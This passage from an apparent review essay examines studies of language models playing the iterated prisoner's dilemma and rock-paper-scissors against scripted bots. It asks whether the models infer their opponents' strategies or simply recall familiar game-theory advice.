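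Another weakness was that Mixtral's behaviour varied widely from game to game when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, depending on how the partner began. Early defections tended to keep Mixtral defecting, and its defection rates clustered around 20% and 90%. A player that was estimating the partner's defection rate would be less affected by the first few moves as the game went on. Its long games against equally cooperative partners should therefore end up similar, but Mixtral's often differed.

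*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* also found that models shifted towards defection against strategies that defected often, and it compared how quickly models and ten people adjusted. According to its results table, the best model needed 2.1 rounds to adjust to an opponent with a fixed strategy, compared with 3.2 for people, and 3.7 rounds after an opponent changed strategy, compared with 5.4 for people.

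These figures deserve little weight. According to the paper's introduction, the models adapt more slowly than people, which contradicts both the abstract and the table. The table also lists an average payoff of 4.25 for the model against fixed strategies, which is too high for its cooperation rate of 81.4%. Under the paper's payoffs, a player that cooperates this often can't average more than 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5 = 3.37 points a round, even if its opponent always cooperates.

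### Opponents that retaliate

Payne and Alloui-Cros included several retaliators, which are the hardest test for a habitual defector. Six of their seven tournaments started with two copies each of ten bots and two language models. Each player faced every other player, and after each of five phases the more successful types gained copies at the expense of the others. The researchers gave the model the payoffs, the chance of the match ending after each round, and up to 20 past moves. They told it to maximise its total score and asked for a reason before each move.

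When a match ends at random, players don't know which round is the last, so they can't safely defect in it. The value of future cooperation also depends on δ, the probability that the match continues after each round. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat or grim trigger can expect 3/(1 − δ) points, and one who always defects against them can expect 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The table gives these totals (ignoring a cap of 30 rounds) beside the two newer models' cooperation rates, averaged over all their opponents.

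| Chance of ending | Always cooperate | Always defect | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When the chance of ending after each round is 75%, the best reply to a retaliator changes from cooperation to defection. Gemini switched to defection and GPT-4o mini didn't, which is why Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini adaptive and strategic. The switch shows that Gemini wasn't cooperating out of habit, but the prompt gave the chance of ending, so Gemini could have decided to defect before seeing a single move. The average match also lasts only 1.3 rounds, which leaves almost no time to learn about the opponent. So although Gemini adjusted to the game, we learn little from this about whether it adjusts to its opponent.

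In the 10% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 matches against grim trigger and cooperated in only 70% of rounds. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have defected first in at least some of these matches. This was a mistake, because while both players are still cooperating, continuing to cooperate earns another 30 points on average and switching to defection earns 14. Once grim trigger has started to retaliate, though, defecting is correct, so a few early mistakes could account for most of the defections. This would fit Gemini's record across the tournament, where it cooperated after 99.2% of the rounds in which both players had cooperated.

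The scores from these matches are harder to interpret because they depend on how long the matches lasted. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 21.9 points against grim trigger, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 24.6. Constant cooperation would earn about 29 in matches of typical length. But over 20 matches, random variation in match length can move the average by about 5 points either way, so the difference between the two models means very little.

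Longer matches may also explain much of the newer Gemini's higher average score against win-stay lose-shift, which was 37.7 points compared with the older model's 29.3. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the improvement to steadier cooperation, since the cooperation rate rose from 61% to 79%. However, a player can earn at most 3 points a round against this bot, plus 2 extra points for defecting at the end. The newer model's matches must therefore have lasted almost 12 rounds on average, when the expected length was just under ten.

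Win-stay lose-shift is also a poor test of whether a model can sustain cooperation. A player that always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, which is the same as a player that always cooperates. A player does worse only if it switches between the two moves. For example, if it defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it earns 5 and then 0 in every round until it defects again, because the bot keeps defecting until then.

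A model's reaction to the previous round gives a better idea of the rule it might be following. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome in the 10% tournament, with three bots for comparison.

| Player | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
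| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Both models come closest to grim trigger, the same rule that fitted Llama 3. A player following this rule is right to cooperate with retaliators and protect itself against defectors, but it doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators. It does all this without identifying the type of opponent. The percentages combine all opponents, so a model that treated each bot differently could also produce them. Separate figures for each bot would distinguish these possibilities, but the paper's head-to-head comparisons cover only Gemini's matches with grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift.

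Some results suggest that the models use more than the last round. In the final tournament, most opponents were other language models and the chance of ending was again 10%. GPT-4o mini cooperated again after 47.3% of the rounds in which only the other player had defected, compared with 15.5% in the earlier tournament. A rule that depends only on the last round would give the same percentage in both tournaments, apart from chance. A model might, for instance, be more forgiving towards partners that had cooperated for a long time. It is unclear whether this earned GPT-4o mini more points, because nobody can compute the best response to a language model as they can for a bot.

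Payne and Alloui-Cros make a similar claim about a tournament in which they kept adding copies of the random bot. Gemini forgave 11.0% of defections there, instead of 3.4%, and they take this to mean that it had learned to forgive random defections. That would be the wrong lesson, because the random bot doesn't reward forgiveness, and cooperating with it earns 1.5 points a round less on average than defecting. The extra forgiveness would make sense only if it went mostly to other opponents.

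The Bayesian bot, one of the ten bots, keeps a probability for each of four possible opponents (tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always cooperate and always defect), updates the probabilities after every move and plays the best reply to the most likely one. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, it grew from two copies to seven. GPT-4o mini grew from two to three and Gemini stayed at two, and they ranked sixth and seventh out of twelve types by points per move. Identifying opponents evidently helped, and the language models gained less from it than a program that checks for only four types of opponent. But each tournament ran only once, so the exact numbers could easily have been different.

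### What the models wrote about their opponents

The main evidence for opponent modelling in these tournaments is the reasons the agents gave for their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 of these reasons and had two language models, a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku, classify a 10% sample. Both classified about three quarters of the sample as involving some modelling of the opponent.

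The coders' standard for modelling the opponent was lower than the term suggests. The Gemini coder generally required a hypothesis about the kind of opponent, such as that it seemed to be playing tit-for-tat. Claude also accepted reasons that merely mentioned the opponent's past moves, such as a decision to cooperate because the other player had just cooperated. A tit-for-tat player could give that reason in every round without forming any hypothesis about its opponent. The coders agreed in 86.6% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.60.

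The paper argues that the reasons the models give are part of how they decide, not explanations added afterwards. For example, when an opponent had just defected, the OpenAI models retaliated 76.2% of the time if their reason involved opponent modelling and never if it didn't, though there were only about 23 cases without it. More importantly, a model about to retaliate will naturally mention the defection, and that alone can be enough for its reason to count as modelling. The correlation would therefore appear whether the reasoning led to the move or the other way round.

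A few mistakes provide more convincing evidence. In one match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, although the random bot had just defected, and the model then cooperated. This move fits the false record better than the real one, which suggests that the written text influenced the choice. Such errors were rare, however, and they do not show that the model had identified its opponent.

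Some reasons contain good inferences. After six rounds of mutual cooperation in the 25% tournament, Gemini wrote that its opponent was either an unconditional cooperator or a reciprocal player such as tit-for-tat. The opponent was win-stay lose-shift, but Gemini could not have distinguished between these bots using that history, so its uncertainty was reasonable. It then cooperated because tit-for-tat would punish a defection.

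This conclusion doesn't follow from the two possibilities Gemini mentioned. Gemini could have defected once, cooperated in the next round and then chosen how to continue. Against tit-for-tat, this would lower the expected total from 12 points to 11.75. Against an unconditional cooperator, it would raise the total from 12 to 18.5, because the model could defect for the rest of the match. The trial was worth making unless Gemini gave an unconditional cooperator a very low probability or was allowing for something like grim trigger. Cooperating turned out well because the tournament had no unconditional cooperator, but Gemini had no information showing that.

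The clearest case of a model identifying its opponent is Gemini's match against the alternating bot. Gemini recognised that the bot strictly alternated between cooperation and defection, correctly predicted that it would defect next, and defected. It also pointed out that defecting would earn more even if the prediction was wrong. Gemini can therefore recognise a simple pattern in the record, but the prediction made no difference to its move. Always defecting would have scored just as well from that point on.

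## Rock-paper-scissors: detecting patterns in an opponent's moves

Rock-paper-scissors has no move that is best whatever the opponent does, unlike a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection always is. A player can therefore choose well only if it has some idea of what the opponent will do next. Random play can't be exploited, but it wins only a third of rounds on average. A habit may happen to beat one bot, but a player that wins well over a third of its rounds against many different bots must be using regularities in how they play.

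### Fifteen bots and 411 people

Two studies of language models use bots and human results from an experiment that the psychologists Brockbank and Vul published in 2024. Each game lasts 300 rounds, and a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who guesses averages 200 points a game, so a positive score doesn't show that a player has detected a pattern, and the studies report win rates instead. The 411 human participants, who made 129,087 choices in total, knew that the bot's strategy was fixed but not what it was.

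Seven of the 15 bots follow a simple rule 90% of the time. The rules are easiest to describe as changes of move. Moving up means switching to the move that beats the previous one (rock to paper, paper to scissors, scissors to rock), and moving down means switching to the move that the previous one beats.

| Bot | Rule | What predicts its next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up from its own last move | The bot's last move |
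| 2 | Moves down from its own last move | The bot's last move |
| 3 | Moves up from the player's last move | The player's last move |
| 4 | Copies the player's last move | The player's last move |
| 5 | Repeats its move after a win, moves up after a loss, moves down after a tie | Both players' last moves |
| 6 | Moves up after a win, moves down after a loss, repeats its move after a tie | Both players' last moves |
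| 7 | Depends on the last result and on its own last change of move | Both players' last moves and the bot's move before that |

Bots 1 and 2 are non-reactive, and the other five are reactive. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 218 people who faced these seven bots. People won between 57.9% and 66.5% of rounds against Bots 1 to 4, about 40% against Bots 5 and 6, and 34.1% against Bot 7, no better than guessing.

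Bot 1 shows how quickly a simple player can learn a rule. Suppose the player uses the transition counter described earlier and starts every tally at 1. The bot departs from its rule once, in round 7.

| Round | Bot plays | Forecast before the round | Player plays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Rock, paper, scissors, rock | One third for each move | Guesses | Varies |
| 5 | Paper | 50% paper | Scissors | Win |
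| 6 | Scissors | 50% scissors | Rock | Win |
| 7 | Scissors (should be rock) | 50% rock | Paper | Loss |
| 8 | Rock | 40% rock, 40% scissors, 20% paper | Rock | Tie |
| 9 | Paper | 60% paper | Scissors | Win |

By round 5 the counter has recorded what follows each move once, which is enough to start winning. The departure from the pattern in round 7 makes its prediction of what follows scissors less certain. Rock is still the best choice in round 8, with an expected score of 3 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 1 point, compared with 0.8 for paper. One more observation that fits the pattern makes the best choice clear, and the counter soon wins nearly 90% of rounds.

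Bots 3 and 4 are a useful pair because a different habit beats each one. A player who always moves up from its own last move wins about 90% of rounds against Bot 4, the copying bot, without looking at what the bot does. The same player ties almost every round against Bot 3, where the winning habit is to move down. Moving down loses almost every round against Bot 4. One participant worked out that Bot 4 was copying and cycled through the moves on purpose. The remembered scores, over 600 points for the participant and about −110 for the bot, correspond to winning roughly 70% of rounds.

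Bot 5 is harder because its changes depend on the result of the previous round. A player who always expects it to move up will keep winning after a win, because the bot moves up again when it loses. But when a departure from the rule produces a tie, the bot begins moving down, and the player keeps tying until the next departure. A loss leads to a run of losses in the same way. The three kinds of run are equally common over a long game, so this player wins only a third of the rounds. To do better, it has to notice that the bot's change depends on the result.

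Bot 7 has nine rules, one for each combination of its last result and its last change:

| Bot's last change | After a win | After a loss | After a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Repeat | Down |
| Down | Down | Up | Repeat |
| Repeat | Repeat | Down | Up |

Every row and every column contains each change once. If the nine situations come up about equally often, a player who tracks only the result, or only the last change, finds all three changes equally common, so the player has to combine the two. Over 300 rounds, each situation comes up about 33 times, which is enough that a short program with nine separate tallies could learn the bot's rules.

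### Early language models

The 2023 Chinchilla experiment tested only prediction, because a program played the move that would beat the model's forecast. Lanctot and colleagues tried four versions of Chinchilla, from 400 million to 70 billion parameters, without training any of them on the game. They ranked players by average points per game minus the points lost to the bot that did best against them. The largest version scored 155.2 (201.0 − 45.8), behind only three of the 43 competition bots, while the smallest scored −212.9. The ability to continue a sequence of moves evidently improved much with size.

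Lanctot and colleagues also trained a game-playing neural network that was not a language model. It earned 120 to 130 points a game against bots it had not faced in training. Also training it to identify its opponent raised its score by about 11 to 16 points a game. This is direct evidence that learning to identify opponents helps, but the gain was modest, perhaps because winning already required much of the same information.

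General-purpose chat models of the same period did poorly when they chose their own moves. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) tested GPT models against four simple opponent patterns, which it describes as easy for people. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random choice in these ten-round games. GPT-4 learned one pattern but still did worse than people. Ten rounds is short, but the transition counter above started winning in round 5.

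Playing more rounds did not solve the problem. Cross and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play the seven bots above for 300 rounds. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it won at most a third of the rounds against every bot except the one that copies.

### Finding the right rule

Cross and colleagues built a more elaborate agent on GPT-4o, called Hypothetical Minds. After each round the agent asks the model to describe the bot's strategy in words. It keeps the five best descriptions, asks the model what the bot would do next if each were true, and then scores them against the bot's actual move. The score V of a description changes as follows, where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one:

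V ← V + 0.3(r − V)

Once a description's score exceeds 0.7, the agent acts on it and stops producing new ones. A description that is right 85% of the time has an average score of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7, so if a bot follows its rule 90% of the time, a correct description of that rule should qualify. However, a single departure from the rule cuts even a perfect score from 1 to 0.4, and the agent starts producing new descriptions again. This may be one reason the agent won only 74% to 77% of rounds against Bots 1 to 3.

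The written descriptions made a large difference. When GPT-4o reasoned about its next move without them, it won 14% to 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots. A 14% win rate is too low for random guessing, which suggests that the model was following a habit or a false theory that happened to lose to the bot.

Hypothetical Minds failed against only one of those four bots, the copying bot, because it often mistook it for Bot 3, which plays the move that beats the player's last one. After playing rock, the agent would expect paper and choose scissors, but the bot would copy the rock and win. The agent did well against the same bot when Llama 3 replaced GPT-4o, so the agent's design did not cause the failure.

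GPT-4o may have beaten the copying bot without any reasoning because it had a habit that happened to work. A model that tends to play whatever beats its own last move would beat this bot, and GPT-4o failed against the other six. This explanation is at least as likely as Cross and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning impaired its performance on this pattern.

The agent then received different kinds of help in three versions of the experiment. In the first, it received a hint about which changes to watch, such as whether the bot's change of move depended on the last result. In the second, it received an example of a different rule of the same general type, and in the third, the bot's actual rule. The table gives the win rates for the three bots that GPT-4o had struggled to beat but could beat with help.

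| Player | Copying bot | Bots 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 57.9–66.5% (range for Bots 1 to 4) | 41.3% and 39.7% |
| Agent without help | Below one third | Slightly above one third |
| Agent with an example of another rule | 38% | 47% and 58% |
| Agent with a hint | 47% | 67% and 72% |
| Agent told the rule | Above 80% | Above 80% |

When the agent knew a bot's rule, it could predict the bot's next move and choose the move that beat it. It had more trouble thinking of the right rule itself. When it received a list of all seven rules, it usually identified the right one from the history and did nearly as well as when it was told the rule. Keeping more than one description of the opponent added little, and making the model's suggestions more random lowered its scores, so the agent's problem was that it proposed the wrong kinds of rules, rather than too few.

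Bot 7 was different, because the agent still did poorly after being told the rule. The description was 352 words long, and to apply it the agent had to work out the last result and the last change, then find the right case among nine. GPT-4o had already been given the rule, but it failed to use it to predict the bot's next move. Each version played only three games against each bot, so small differences between the results mean little, but the jump from about 40% to over 80% is too large to be luck.

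### A habit that one bot rewards and another punishes

The pair of bots described earlier from Zheng and colleagues' study tests whether models change a habit when it stops working. The table shows how many more rounds each player won than the bot, on average, in 50-round games.

| Player | Bot that repeats after a win | Bot that repeats after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
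| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |

A player who knew the rule would win about 30 more rounds than the bot. Neither people nor models came close to that. Each model's figure is an average of only three games, and a player who guessed would usually average within about 7 wins of the bot over that many games. Only GPT-4o's result against the first bot and DeepSeek-R1's result against the second are clearly outside that range.

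DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, lost an average of 20 more rounds than it won in each 50-round game. Choosing moves at random would have given it an even record on average. The other reasoning models, o1 and Claude 3.7, showed no consistent advantage over the rest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do well when a game has a clear solution and less well when they have to infer what the opponent is doing.

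People repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often against the second bot than against the first. This was the right direction to change, because the second bot usually repeats its losing move and the first usually changes it. The models hardly changed their responses. By the definition used here, people adapted to the bots a little, and the models mostly did not.

### Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1

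The strongest evidence that newer models can learn an opponent's pattern comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B in late 2025. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots, or 90,000 moves per model. The prompt included the full record of earlier rounds and asked the model to consider the opponent's strategy. The models could reason before answering but had to reply with only a move. Every round was a separate request, so a model that worked out the bot's rule in one round had to infer it again from the record in the next.

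Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the seven fixed-rule bots. Wang and colleagues plot the win rates without listing the figures, but the pattern is clear:

- Against Bots 1 to 4, people and all the models won far more than a third of rounds.
- Against Bots 5 and 6, people and GPT OSS 120B stayed close to a third, while the other three models did considerably better.
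- Against Bot 7, nobody did noticeably better than guessing.

GPT-4o needed hints to make real progress against Bots 5 and 6, so the newer models' success suggests that they are better at finding an unfamiliar rule. The comparison isn't exact, since Hypothetical Minds tested GPT-4o with a different procedure. But the newer models also had far less structure, with no list of hypotheses and no scores carried over from earlier rounds.

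The three stronger models also reached their highest win rates sooner than people did. According to Wang and colleagues, people eventually reached similar rates, though this can hardly be true against Bots 5 and 6, where people won only about 40% of rounds overall. Memory may explain part of the difference in speed, since people saw each result as the round ended and had to remember earlier ones, while the models had a written record of every previous move. Giving people the same record could show how much this matters.

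GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long record, which would resemble Llama 2's return to cooperation when it saw the full history of a prisoner's dilemma. One test would be to show the model only the last 30 or 40 rounds, which are enough to learn any of the first six rules. If the decline disappeared, the long prompt would be the likely cause.

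### Programs that predict a player's moves

To find the programs mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and builds on the better ones. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a program that gives each move a probability of one third.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposes changes to the code.
3. The system adjusts up to ten numbers in the new program to fit the recorded games.
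4. It scores the program on how much probability it gave to the moves actually played and on how simple the code is.
5. Programs with good scores become the starting point for further changes.

The search used half of the recorded games, and the researchers tested the resulting programs on the other half. For each player, they then chose the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. Guessing scores 0.333 on this scale. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, meaning it typically gave a probability of about 49% to the move Gemini made. The programs predicted at least as well as a neural network trained on the same games, but much of each player's behaviour remained unpredictable.

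All the chosen programs combine an opponent table, which records what the bot tends to do, with a value table, which records how well the player's own moves have done. The opponent table's size shows how much of the bot's past play it uses. A table of size 3 has one entry for each move the bot can make. A 3×3 table has a separate set of entries for each possible last move by the bot, and a 3×3×3 table has a set for each possible pair of its last two moves.

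| Table | Used in the program for | What it takes into account | Rules it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent table, 3 | People, GPT OSS 120B | How often the bot plays each move | None of the seven |
| Opponent table, 3×3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | The bot's last move | Bots 1 and 2 |
| Opponent table, 3×3×3 | GPT 5.1 | The bot's last two moves | Bots 1 and 2 |
| Value table, 3×3×3 | All except GPT OSS 120B | Both players' last moves | Bots 1 to 6 |

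Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more often because they keep more complex models of the opponent. The last column, which follows from the bots' rules, raises a problem for this explanation. The stronger models' advantage over people was especially large against Bots 5 and 6, whose moves depend on what both players did. None of the opponent tables includes the player's move, so only the value table has the information needed to represent those rules.

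The value table doesn't predict the bot's moves. After a round in which the player chose rock and the bot chose paper, it might record that scissors has usually scored well in the next round. A player could beat Bot 5 with a set of such entries without predicting the bot's next move. Xie and colleagues raised this possibility when they objected to treating a good score as evidence of opponent modelling. The programs show that it is realistic, because such a player would do well against six of the seven bots.

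The program for people also has a large value table, so the table's size can't explain why people won less often. But the programs for the models also learn from moves the player didn't make. If the bot chose rock, the player can tell that paper would have won, even if it played something else. The program for people updates only the value of the move it chose, so it learns less from each round. Its value table also uses a running average of the bot's recent moves, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's uses the exact last move. Either difference could slow learning, and the study doesn't test them separately.

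The difference between the opponent tables of Gemini and GPT 5.1 deserves even less weight. Each of the three models' programs predicted the other models' moves almost as well as those models' own programs did, with a loss of at most 0.017 on the scale above. The 3×3×3 table in GPT 5.1's program is therefore weak evidence that GPT 5.1 considers more of the past than Gemini does. The evidence for a difference between people and models is stronger, because the program for people predicted the models less well than their own programs did, and the models' programs also predicted people less well than the program for people did.

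These programs are best treated only as hypotheses, because many programs of different complexity predicted the moves almost equally well. Of those that fitted people and Gemini 2.5 Pro well, nearly all included a value table, and most but not all included an opponent table. The language model that wrote the programs could also draw on the research literature and was instructed to write models of human behaviour, so it may have used familiar components whenever they were good enough.

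As a further check, the researchers replayed recorded games and had the programs choose a move in each round. The programs' win rates were close to the real ones. However, the history in each replay stayed the same whatever the programs chose. In live play, a program that differed slightly from the player could produce a different history, and its moves could then drift further from the player's. Even a perfect match in live play would not rule out that the model was reasoning about the bot's rule in words.

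The authors disclose that they all worked for Google during the study. Google makes the Gemini models they tested, and one of those models also wrote the programs. GPT 5.1, a competitor's model, did about as well as Gemini, so the main comparison with people doesn't depend on Google's models alone.

### Opponents that learn

The other eight bots, which Wang and colleagues call adaptive, look for patterns in the player's moves. Each counts what the player has done in certain situations, uses those counts to predict the player's next move, and always plays the move that beats the prediction. The simplest counts how often the player moves up, moves down or repeats. The most complex keeps separate counts for each combination of the last result and the player's last change of move.

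One of the scripted bots counts which move the player makes after each of the player's own moves. Suppose that after playing rock, the player has so far followed with paper five times, scissors three times and rock twice. The player has just played rock. The bot predicts paper and plays scissors, so the best reply is rock. If the player plays rock, the count for rock after rock rises to three, but paper still leads and the bot plays scissors again. Rock therefore wins three rounds in a row. The counts for rock and paper are then level at five, and the bot chooses at random between predicting rock and predicting paper. If the player plays rock once more, rock takes the lead and the bot switches to paper.

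A player who only looks at the bot's moves sees a run of scissors and keeps playing rock, which loses once the bot switches to paper. A player who considers what the bot has learned can predict the switch and change to scissors. Game theorists describe these players as reasoning at different levels. A level-0 player doesn't try to predict the opponent. A level-1 player predicts the opponent but assumes the opponent isn't doing the same. A level-2 player allows for an opponent who also makes predictions.

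The learning bots are level-1 players, and Wang and colleagues place all the programs they found at the same level. This fits the results fairly well. Level-1 reasoning is enough against a bot with a fixed rule, because the rule stays the same whatever the player has done. Against a learning bot, it works only while the bot's counts keep pointing to the same move. Both people and models won less often against the learning bots than against most of the others. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of rounds, so the bots were exploiting them. Gemini and GPT 5.1 were not exploited, but they won only slightly more than a third.

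Bot 7 doesn't fit this account, because it follows a fixed rule that a level-1 player could learn. The failure against it looks more like a limit on how many conditions a player can combine. The same limit could explain some of the models' trouble against learning bots, because anticipating them means keeping the same counts as the bot over hundreds of rounds. A model might infer that the bot is learning from its moves and still get the counts wrong.

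There is some indirect evidence against level-2 reasoning. One of the standard models that Wang and colleagues used for comparison includes an opponent who anticipates the player's choices. It predicted the moves of people and language models less well than the new programs did, but it also learns differently, so its poorer fit may have nothing to do with levels. A more direct test would be to tell a language model exactly how a learning bot makes its predictions, as Cross and colleagues did with the fixed rules, and give it the bot's current counts. If the language model then won easily, it had earlier failed because it didn't work out the bot's method or didn't keep the counts. If it still lost, the problem would be in using the bot's prediction to choose a reply.

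## Recognizing a familiar game or strategy instead of inferring it

A model that beats an unfamiliar rock-paper-scissors bot has probably learned something from the bot's moves, because it is unlikely to have read how to respond to that bot. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a model can follow the usual advice without inferring anything from its opponent's moves, because its training text includes decades of writing about the game, tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. When that advice happens to be right, the model gets the same score as if it had adapted.

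### What the prompt gives away

Prior knowledge can replace different steps between the history and the move, depending on what the model recognizes.

| Case | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| It recognizes the game | Nothing, if it just makes a standard move such as defecting |
| The prompt names the opponent's strategy | Recall the rule, predict the next move and choose a reply |
| The prompt lists candidate strategies | Decide which one fits the history, then predict and reply |
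| It matches an unnamed opponent to a strategy it has read about | Think of the candidates, decide which one fits, then predict and reply |

A list of possible strategies can make the opponent's strategy much easier to identify. Suppose the only candidates are tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect, and the player defects in round 1 while the bot cooperates. If the bot then defects in round 2, it must be tit-for-tat. Without the list, it could also be grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift. But if the bot is actually playing a strategy missing from the list, the player can misidentify it. A player who mistakes grim trigger for tit-for-tat will go back to cooperating and score nothing round after round.

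Some prompts tell the agent much of what it would otherwise have to infer. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the game and suggests considering tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and "more complex patterns" as strategies. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), one version of the agent asks a language model to infer the opponent's strategy from the history, but the prompt also tells the model to strongly expect a particular strategy. A simulation then picks the move. In another version, a hand-coded formula replaces the language model and chooses from a fixed list.

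*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* also tells the model that it is playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Fontana and colleagues leave out the game's name but keep the standard labels and payoffs. Akata and colleagues use neutral letters as labels, which removes one clue, but they keep the order of the payoffs.

One prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) is much harder to recognize. The moves are A and B, and the payoffs are numbers such as 4.2 and 9.6. B earns each player more whatever the other does, like defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in that game, though, the model gets more when both choose B (7.9 points) than when both choose A (4.2). From the payoffs alone, one would expect the opponent to choose B, but it chose A in some rounds of the sample history, so a model has to use the history to forecast well.

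### When matching counts as opponent modelling

When an opponent's strategy isn't named, matching its past moves to a known strategy is a legitimate form of opponent modelling, even if the model learned that strategy from a book. The history determines which strategy the model picks, so a different history would lead to a different forecast. The Bayesian bot in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments also works from a ready-made list of four strategies, and it is clearly modelling its opponents. Only two of the four were in the tournaments, so a list can be useful without containing every opponent.

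Das and Dube studied how a model confuses tit-for-tat with constant defection. They named neither the game nor the opponent's strategy in their prompts, and they tracked the model's belief about its opponent as it reasoned. In one game against a bot that always cooperates, the model's probability of defecting rose sharply once it had identified the bot's type correctly. Familiarity with that type may have helped, but the model still had to infer it from the record of moves.

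Recognizing a strategy becomes a confound when the model also recalls a standard reply to it. The usual advice against tit-for-tat is to cooperate, which is right until the last round when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the best plan changes. Over ten rounds, cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 34 points, while cooperating in odd rounds and defecting in even ones earns 38. A model that correctly identifies tit-for-tat but still follows the usual plan has modelled its opponent without working out the best response.

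### New stories for old games

One way to find out whether a model is responding to the payoffs is to change the story around them. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, combined five stories with four games and collected 300 choices for each of the 20 combinations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The stories were about heads of state, company bosses, industry leaders discussing environmental rules, colleagues competing for a promotion, and friends. The games were:

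- the prisoner's dilemma,
- snowdrift, where cooperating is the better reply to a defector,
- stag hunt, where each player should do what the other does,
- prisoner's delight, where cooperating is always better.

A model that chooses by payoffs should respond to the game, whatever story it is framed in. In a statistical model of GPT-3.5's choices, however, the story was on average about three times as important as the game. GPT-3.5 often defected even in prisoner's delight, where cooperating always earns the higher payoff. For GPT-4, the game was about three times as important as the story. For Llama 2, the two were closer in importance, with the game slightly ahead.

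When the story was about friends, GPT-4 cooperated in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating in a single round always earns fewer points than defecting. In the other stories, it mostly defected in both snowdrift and the prisoner's dilemma. Its explanations often described other games as versions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it may have defected in snowdrift because it mistook the game for the more famous one. But defecting is also the right choice in snowdrift if the other player is expected to cooperate, so the moves alone don't prove this. The models are old, and each game lasted one round, so they had no chance to learn about an opponent.

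Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with consequences such as starvation in place of points. Cooperation stayed high, and when asked, the models identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. That doesn't prove that recognition caused the cooperation, because a model might name the game when asked without having used that knowledge to play. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the models cooperated in the undisguised game, since its main results describe mostly defection.

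### Five models without the usual vocabulary

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided the traditional language altogether. They called the moves L and R but kept the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The main experiment had no opponent. The researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

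Most of the answers resembled published strategies. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly, and Gemini's were close to win-stay lose-shift. Claude's matched Forgiver, which defects only if the other player alone defected in the last round. Llama's followed a generous version of tit-for-tat, and GPT-5's fell between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver.

It is tempting to conclude that the models were reciting strategies they had read about. But any player that cooperates after mutual cooperation, and defects after the other player alone has defected, has only two replies left to choose. All four combinations have names:

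| After only the player defected | After both defected | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | Grim trigger |
| Cooperate | Defect | Tit-for-tat |
| Defect | Cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Forgiver |

A player that had never read about the game would land on one of these too, so the resemblance is no evidence of recall.

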